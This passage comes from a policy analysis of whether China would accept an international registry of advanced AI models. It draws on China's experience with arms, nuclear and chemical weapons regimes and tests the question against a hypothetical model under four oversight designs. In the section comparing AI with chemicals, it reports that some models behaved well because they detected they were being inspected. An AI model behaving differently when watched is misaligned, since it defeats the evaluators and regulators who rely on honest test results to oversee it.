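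China also had much to gain from joining. Japan had left large numbers of chemical weapons in China at the end of the Second World War, and the Convention requires members to destroy any chemical weapons they abandoned on another member's territory. Membership also protected trade. Since 2000, the Convention has barred members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, a serious matter for a country with a large chemical industry. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 proposed a similar link between AI rules and market access.

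China sought to limit inspections on demand under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty lets any member request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can block it. When China ratified the treaty, it declared that members must not abuse this right or use it to compromise security interests unrelated to chemical weapons.

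China had some reason to worry about challenge inspections. In 1993 the United States insisted that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, and an inspection in a Saudi port found none. But no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, so China has never had to show whether it would admit one.

China has also been reluctant to see members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons punished. In 2021 it voted against suspending Syria's voting rights for using chemical weapons and failing to declare them fully, but the suspension passed.

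### Why China accepted

Scholars disagree about how much of China's cooperation on arms control came from concern for its reputation and how much from outside pressure. In *Social States* (2008), the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston argued that Chinese diplomats came to care about praise and criticism from their peers, and that this helps explain why China joined some arms control agreements that limited its own power. Evan Medeiros, in *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), put more weight on the sanctions and incentives the United States used to change China's policies on weapons exports.

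Medeiros's explanation fits the nuclear case well, since China made several of its promises while the United States was still withholding the cooperation agreement. Johnston's seems better for the arms register, where China had little to gain except reputation. But reputation alone didn't bring China back to the Register. For nine years it was the only major arms exporter boycotting it, and it returned only after the United States dropped its footnote.

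Neither reputation nor American pressure seems strictly necessary to explain why China accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention. China declared no stockpile, so it had no weapons to give up, and it stood to gain the clean-up of those Japan had left in China. The United States and Russia took on the same duties. A Chinese official could defend the Convention at home on these grounds alone.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

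Chemicals and reactors are much easier to inspect than models. Plants stay in place, and a chemical such as thionyl chloride has the same properties everywhere. A developer can copy a model's weights in minutes, so an inspector who has examined one copy doesn't know whether there are others elsewhere. The model may also gain new abilities when someone trains it further or connects it to better tools. TC260 reports that some models have behaved well because they detected that they were being inspected.

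The arms register has a safeguard that an AI register would mostly lack. If the seller doesn't report an arms sale, the buyer still may, as Pakistan did, but a training run inside one company has no second party to report it.

For inspectors, data centres are the part of AI most like a chemical plant. They are large, use a lot of electricity and contain chips that can be counted, but counting the chips doesn't show what the company computed with them. Models are easier to inspect in one respect, because an evaluator with a test account can question them from abroad.

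The time it takes to make a treaty is also a problem, because AI developers replace their best models within months. Governments negotiated over chemical weapons for more than a decade before they had a treaty, which took effect four years later.

The political stakes may matter even more than the technical difficulties. China let inspectors into civilian reactors but kept them away from its nuclear weapons, and it opened chemical plants to inspection after renouncing chemical weapons. It has renounced nothing in AI, which it expects to be useful both commercially and militarily. Whether it would accept inspections of a leading AI laboratory would therefore depend largely on whether it saw the laboratory as more like a civilian chemical plant or a nuclear weapons facility.

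### The five questions for the three regimes

| Question | UN arms register | IAEA safeguards in China | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report? | Governments, voluntarily | The Chinese government | Companies, through their government |
| To whom? | The UN Secretary-General | The IAEA | The OPCW |
| What triggers the duty? | Exporting or importing a major weapon | China's decision to list a facility, or nuclear cooperation with a state that has no nuclear weapons | Activities with listed chemicals, mostly above fixed quantities |
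| Who checks? | Nobody officially, though outsiders can compare reports | IAEA inspectors, at sites they choose from China's list | OPCW inspectors |
| What follows from failure? | No penalty | The IAEA can refer a breach to the UN Security Council, where China has a veto | Members can suspend a country's rights, and can refer grave cases to the UN |

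## Whether experience of domestic filing makes international registration acceptable

The cases differ most in where reports go and who checks them.

| Case | Who must report? | To whom? | What triggers the duty? | Who checks? | What follows from failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm registry | Companies | CAC | A public service that could influence or mobilise opinion | CAC, mostly on paper | Fines, removal from app stores |
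| Large-model filing | Companies | Local CAC office, then the central CAC | The same, before launch | CAC and its contractors, who question the model | No launch |
| TC260's Framework | Nobody | Nobody | None, only a risk grade | Companies, third parties and regulators, as proposed | Nothing |
| First three IDAIS statements | Developers | Their own government | Compute or capability | Regulators and auditors, with an international audit of national rules | A halt to the model, loss of market access |
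| China's official proposals | Unspecified | Unspecified | Risk level | An undefined global testing system | Nothing specific |
| WAICO agreement | Nobody | Nobody | None | Nobody | Nothing |
| UN arms register | Governments, voluntarily | UN | A transfer of major weapons | Outsiders who compare reports | Nothing |
| IAEA safeguards in China | The government | IAEA | Mainly the listing of a civilian site | IAEA inspectors | Referral to the Security Council |
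| Chemical Weapons Convention | Companies, through the government | OPCW | Mostly quantities of listed chemicals | OPCW inspectors | Suspension of rights |

Under the AI rules that China enforces, every report stays with the Chinese authorities. But China sends reports abroad about weapons, nuclear sites and chemicals, and it admits foreign inspectors for the last two.

### The argument from familiarity

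One argument for expecting China to accept an international register of AI models has three premises:

1. China already has working routines for AI filing.
2. An international register would ask for similar things.
3. Routine lowers the cost of joining, and that cost decides whether China accepts.

Domestic filing routines exist, but whether an international register would resemble them depends on its design. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed published proposal, recommends that each government keep a confidential register of the most capable models. Developers would report a model before public deployment and confirm or update the entry twice a year. Registration would not involve a licence or any compulsory safety standard.

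| Information that McKernon and colleagues want | Do Chinese filings ask for it? |
|---|---|
| Who developed the model and what it does | Yes |
| General architecture | Yes |
| Amount, type and source of training data | Yes for sources, less clear for amounts |
| Test results | Yes, but mainly about content |
| Security of the model and monitoring after release | Partly |
| Training compute, number of parameters, hardware | No clear requirement in the published rules |
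| Whether the weights are open | No clear requirement in the published rules |

A Chinese compliance officer would recognise much of this form. The biggest difference is in the test results, because the Chinese tests don't measure dangerous abilities such as hacking. McKernon and colleagues considered capability tests inadequate in 2024, so they suggested using compute, parameters and training data as rough substitutes when deciding which models to include. China doesn't use any of these three measures to decide which models must be filed.

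The McKernon register would start at public deployment, as Chinese filing does, so both would miss a model that a company used only internally. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes starting much earlier. A developer would need a licence for any model above a compute threshold and would describe the training data, procedures and hardware to its national regulator before creating the model. Chinese filing is good preparation for the McKernon register but much less so for this licensing scheme.

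Chinese AI regulators, or their colleagues, would also have to write reports instead of receiving them, answer questions about gaps and decide what to withhold. Some Chinese officials do this regularly, but they work on chemicals, reactors and arms exports.

The claim about burden is the weakest part of the argument. China complained about the burden of the UN arms register, but it reported for five years and then left because of Taiwan, so an established reporting routine was not enough to keep it in. It signed the Chemical Weapons Convention before building its domestic control system, which shows that it did not need an existing routine to join.

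Political risks seem to matter more. A provincial CAC official may find a new form manageable, but the Foreign Ministry and the Party leadership have to consider what the United States would learn from it. Trager and colleagues warn that governments might use an international monitoring body to study their rivals' leading companies. They add that the IAEA was easier to govern because the major powers all wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, whereas their interests in AI diverge.

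Supporters of the familiarity argument can reasonably reply that the CAC has repeatedly extended its registry, so it could add compute and capability to the form. Officials could then compile a national report from the files, as they already do with chemical declarations. Even a report with little detail could be useful. Pi and colleagues found that entries that reveal little individually can together show how fast a country's AI industry is growing and which firms dominate it.

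This reply shows that China could comply fairly quickly once it decided to join, but it gives much less reason to think that China would join.

### The argument from sovereignty

The opposing argument is that China will not accept outside oversight, because AI oversight in China answers to the party-state and official texts on international AI governance are based on sovereignty.

The description of domestic oversight is mostly right, although foreign auditors have a small role. *Can China's AI governance experience travel?* (富, 2026) reports that Huawei was certified in March 2026 under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The Swiss-based company SGS did the audit, and the certificate covers nearly 100 sites worldwide. Certification was voluntary, and the standard concerns Huawei's management rather than the abilities of its models. Still, one of China's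 most politically sensitive technology companies let a foreign firm judge how it governs AI.

Chinese scholars also emphasize sovereignty. Zhang Shuyan and Chen Zhimin (2026) of Fudan University define "sovereign AI" as state-led governance that exercises supreme authority at home and independence abroad. But they want states to gain more influence over international rules, and they describe the autonomy they want as open. China's statement on cyber sovereignty allows a state to seek other countries' help in exercising jurisdiction abroad, in a spirit of restraint, comity and reciprocity. Neither text treats sovereignty as a reason to avoid all international obligations.

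The conclusion that China will refuse outside oversight also conflicts with its record. China lets OPCW inspectors visit its chemical plants, even though it defends its sovereignty as firmly in chemistry as in computing. One could reasonably answer that advanced AI is more valuable and more secret than the chemicals made in those plants, but then the obstacle is strategic value rather than sovereignty, and it would make the United States hesitate too.

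China's call for a global testing system is weaker evidence against the sovereignty argument. *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026) describes the proposal as covering the "cybersecurity risk levels" of large models. A system with that scope might not test whether a model can help make a biological weapon or deceive its developers. China also has not offered to let foreigners run the tests on its models.

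### Oversight by consent

The record better fits a third reading, in which Chinese officials regard outside oversight as compatible with sovereignty if China has consented to the rules and its own government administers them at home. China chooses which nuclear sites to list for the IAEA. Its chemical companies report to Chinese authorities, who prepare the declarations for the OPCW.

"Administers" means that the Chinese government receives the companies' information first and deals with the international body on their behalf. It can't mean that China controls everything, because the OPCW's inspectors are not Chinese officials and reach their own findings.

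The danger of this reading is that it can explain anything. If China signs a treaty, it has consented, and if it refuses, it has protected its sovereignty. Most governments could describe their own behaviour in the same way. To be useful, the reading has to name the terms in advance. The older cases suggest these:

- Companies report through the Chinese government.
- The United States accepts the same duties.
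- Nobody presents Taiwan as a state.
- Military programmes that China wants to keep stay outside.
- China gains something, such as trade or better security.

No single case proves that China needs all of these conditions, and it gained little from the arms register except reputation. But the list makes the consent reading testable. If China rejected a UN register that met every condition, the sovereignty argument would look much stronger. If it let companies report directly to the UN, the consent reading would be too cautious.

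### One model under four designs

Suppose a company in Chengdu trains a model called Lanting, which finishes training in March 2027. Lanting uses a trillion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) and learns from 50 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying these two numbers together and then by six:

6 × 10¹² × (5 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁶ operations

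The company's engineers use Lanting for six months to find software flaws and help build its successor. In September the company publishes the weights but offers no chatbot or other service. Chinese rules would require no filing during the six months of internal use, and it is unclear whether they would require one for the release.

A release on this scale is realistic. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion total parameters.

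Lanting would exceed most proposed thresholds. It used 300 times the 10²⁴ operations that Trager and colleagues gave as an example in 2023. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, suggests a range of about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷. It also says that TC260's framework has a tier for advanced systems near 10²⁶, but this is doubtful because TC260 gave no figure when it proposed a threshold in version 1.0, and its later grading scheme uses other factors.

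| Design | When Lanting first appears | What leaves China | What outsiders can check before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common template, national registers | Shortly before release | Nothing, unless governments share entries | Nothing |
| Government summaries to a secretariat | Before or during training, if compute is the trigger | A short official report | Only whether the report is consistent |
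| Mutually recognised tests | Before release | A grade and the test method | The quality of the Chinese laboratory |
| Outside inspection | During training or internal use | Whatever China lets inspectors record | The model, the records and the data centre |

#### A common template with national registers

The developer fills in an agreed form and sends it to a Chinese register. McKernon and colleagues would also require businesses that use a powerful model to verify that it is registered, so a Brazilian bank would have to check that Lanting is on the register before installing it. Brazil could recognise the Chinese registration or require its own.

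China would find it hard to object to a separate Brazilian register, because it said in the Global AI Governance Initiative that suppliers of AI products and services should accept the jurisdiction of the countries they serve. The Chengdu company might reply that it doesn't serve Brazil, because the bank only downloaded a file. A template would therefore need to specify who registers an open model, and the bank may be the only party that Brazil can easily reach.

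China would accept this design most easily, but it provides the least oversight. Nobody reports the six months of internal use, and the Chinese entry may never be shared outside China, so this isn't yet international registration.

#### Government summaries to a secretariat

Under this form of international registration, the Chinese government would give an international secretariat a summary of a company's model, including the computation used to train it (for example, 3 × 10²⁶ operations), its purpose, and whether anyone has tested its hacking ability. The summary could omit the company's name. China would first need a domestic rule requiring developers to report large training runs, so that the government had the information to pass on.

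This design fits the consent reading well, because Beijing would control the wording and the secretariat would have no contact with the developer. But the secretariat would need to decide early how to list a model from a company in Taipei, or China could withdraw, as it did from the arms register.

The secretariat couldn't verify the report while Lanting was inside the company. After September, anyone could count its parameters and test its abilities, though they couldn't calculate the compute exactly without knowing how much data the company had used. Open release thus provides a late check that isn't available for closed models, a little like the importer's report in the arms trade. If China had left Lanting out, other governments would have good reason to ask why.

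#### Mutually recognised tests

In this version a Chinese laboratory tests Lanting before release, and Kenya accepts the grade. China has a useful precedent in aviation. Trager and colleagues quote a provision of its civil aviation law under which China recognises foreign crew licences and airworthiness certificates if the rules behind them meet the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, so Chinese officials don't retest every foreign pilot.

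Recognition is also becoming a common measure of AI governance. The country indicators in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) include membership of international accreditation arrangements and participation in joint evaluations.

AI has no agreed minimum standard like ICAO's, and 富 lists producing test reports that foreign regulators trust among the remaining hurdles. Open weights make testing harder. Suppose Lanting refuses 97 of 100 requests to attack a computer network, but someone retrains it in a weekend and it then refuses only five. A grade based on the first result would badly mislead Kenya, so the laboratory would have to test a version with the safeguards removed, which China's filing tests don't do.

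Trager and colleagues propose a more demanding kind of recognition, jurisdictional certification, in which an International AI Organization would certify countries instead of companies or models. It would examine whether China had adequate rules and enforced them, while only Chinese regulators would deal with Lanting's developer. Trager and colleagues chose this arrangement partly to ease the fear that international staff would leak the secrets of leading laboratories.

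China might accept that division of labour but reject the penalties. Countries in the scheme could ban imports of products containing AI from an uncertified country and refuse to sell it advanced chips. China would probably see this as the kind of technological exclusion it condemns in its position paper. Withholding chips would also be a weaker threat than usual, because the United States already restricts their sale to China.

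#### Outside inspection

International inspectors visit the Chengdu company in May, while Lanting is still in internal use. They count chips, read training records and question the model. This is the only one of the four designs in which outsiders could find out for themselves what the company was doing before release.

Inspectors would lack some important tools. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews proposals for bodies like the IAEA and finds that these proposals depend on technology that isn't ready, such as chips that measure their own use, cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules, and verification that protects private information. Without these tools, inspectors would have to see more of a company's secrets to reach a reliable conclusion.

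China is least likely to accept this design. The inspection would also lose much of its value in September, when any laboratory could download Lanting and test it. Inspectors would be most useful before then, while the model is still internal, but that is also when the company and the government would most want to keep them out.

### Legal barriers to sending filing data abroad

Even a willing Chinese developer might not be allowed to send its filing to an international register. The best-known barrier is Article 36 of the Data Security Law, translated in DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). It bars organisations and individuals from giving data stored in mainland China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A company that does so can be fined up to one million yuan, or five million in serious cases, and may lose its business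 licence.

The law defines data as any record of information, so a self-assessment report counts as data. But a UN secretariat that only collected forms would probably not be a foreign law enforcement body. An organisation that investigated violations or a foreign regulator with power to punish the developer would be closer to one.

Other articles could apply even if Article 36 did not. The government can restrict exports of "important data", a category that officials define by sector and region, and can impose export controls on certain data. State bodies must also keep the commercial secrets they collect confidential and may not provide them to others illegally. The CAC would therefore need a legal basis to send its files to Geneva.

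The state secrets law, revised in 2024, is also relevant to international registration. LexisNexis' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) translates the definition of state secrets as matters that bear on national security and interests, that the authorities have identified through legal procedures, and that only a limited group may know for a certain time. An ordinary AI filing isn't automatically a state secret, but a record of how Lanting performs against Chinese power grids might well become one.

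The revised law also protects "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if disclosed. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* points out that the law doesn't define them clearly. Officials might classify the questions they put to models during filing as work secrets. According to Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect*, the revision mainly affects government agencies and companies with access to state secrets. Those companies could include an AI developer with military or police customers.

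These laws give the Chinese government control over what leaves the country, but they don't prevent it from agreeing to share information. Article 36 itself requires the authorities to handle foreign requests according to treaties that China has joined, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. If China ratified an agreement on AI registration, it could approve a standard report and keep the underlying files in China.

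The barriers therefore matter most when companies report directly to a register, and much less when the government writes a summary. The state secrets law also puts secrecy work under the Communist Party's leadership, so Party officials might decide which facts about Lanting a summary could include.

### The American order and reciprocity

A reciprocal register requires the United States to report too, but American policy currently relies on companies' cooperation. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, told agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners.

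The section on these models states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence, "preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May.

The order conflicts in spirit with the plan by Trager and colleagues, which depends on national licences. It conflicts less with the McKernon register, because a developer could report a model without asking permission to release it. Congress could still pass a stricter law, but the order itself creates no reporting duty that Washington could ask Beijing to match.

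The United States briefly had such a duty. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold Lanting would have crossed. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The new trigger would also be difficult to share. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified process for measuring their hacking abilities. China would struggle to adopt a threshold it isn't allowed to see, and the United States would be reluctant to show its main rival how it tests for cyberweapons. A shared register would need a separate, public trigger, such as training compute.

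Under this framework, an American company with a model as powerful as Lanting could decline to show it to the US government. China could still require the Chengdu company to report Lanting, but it would then be exchanging a compulsory disclosure for a voluntary one.
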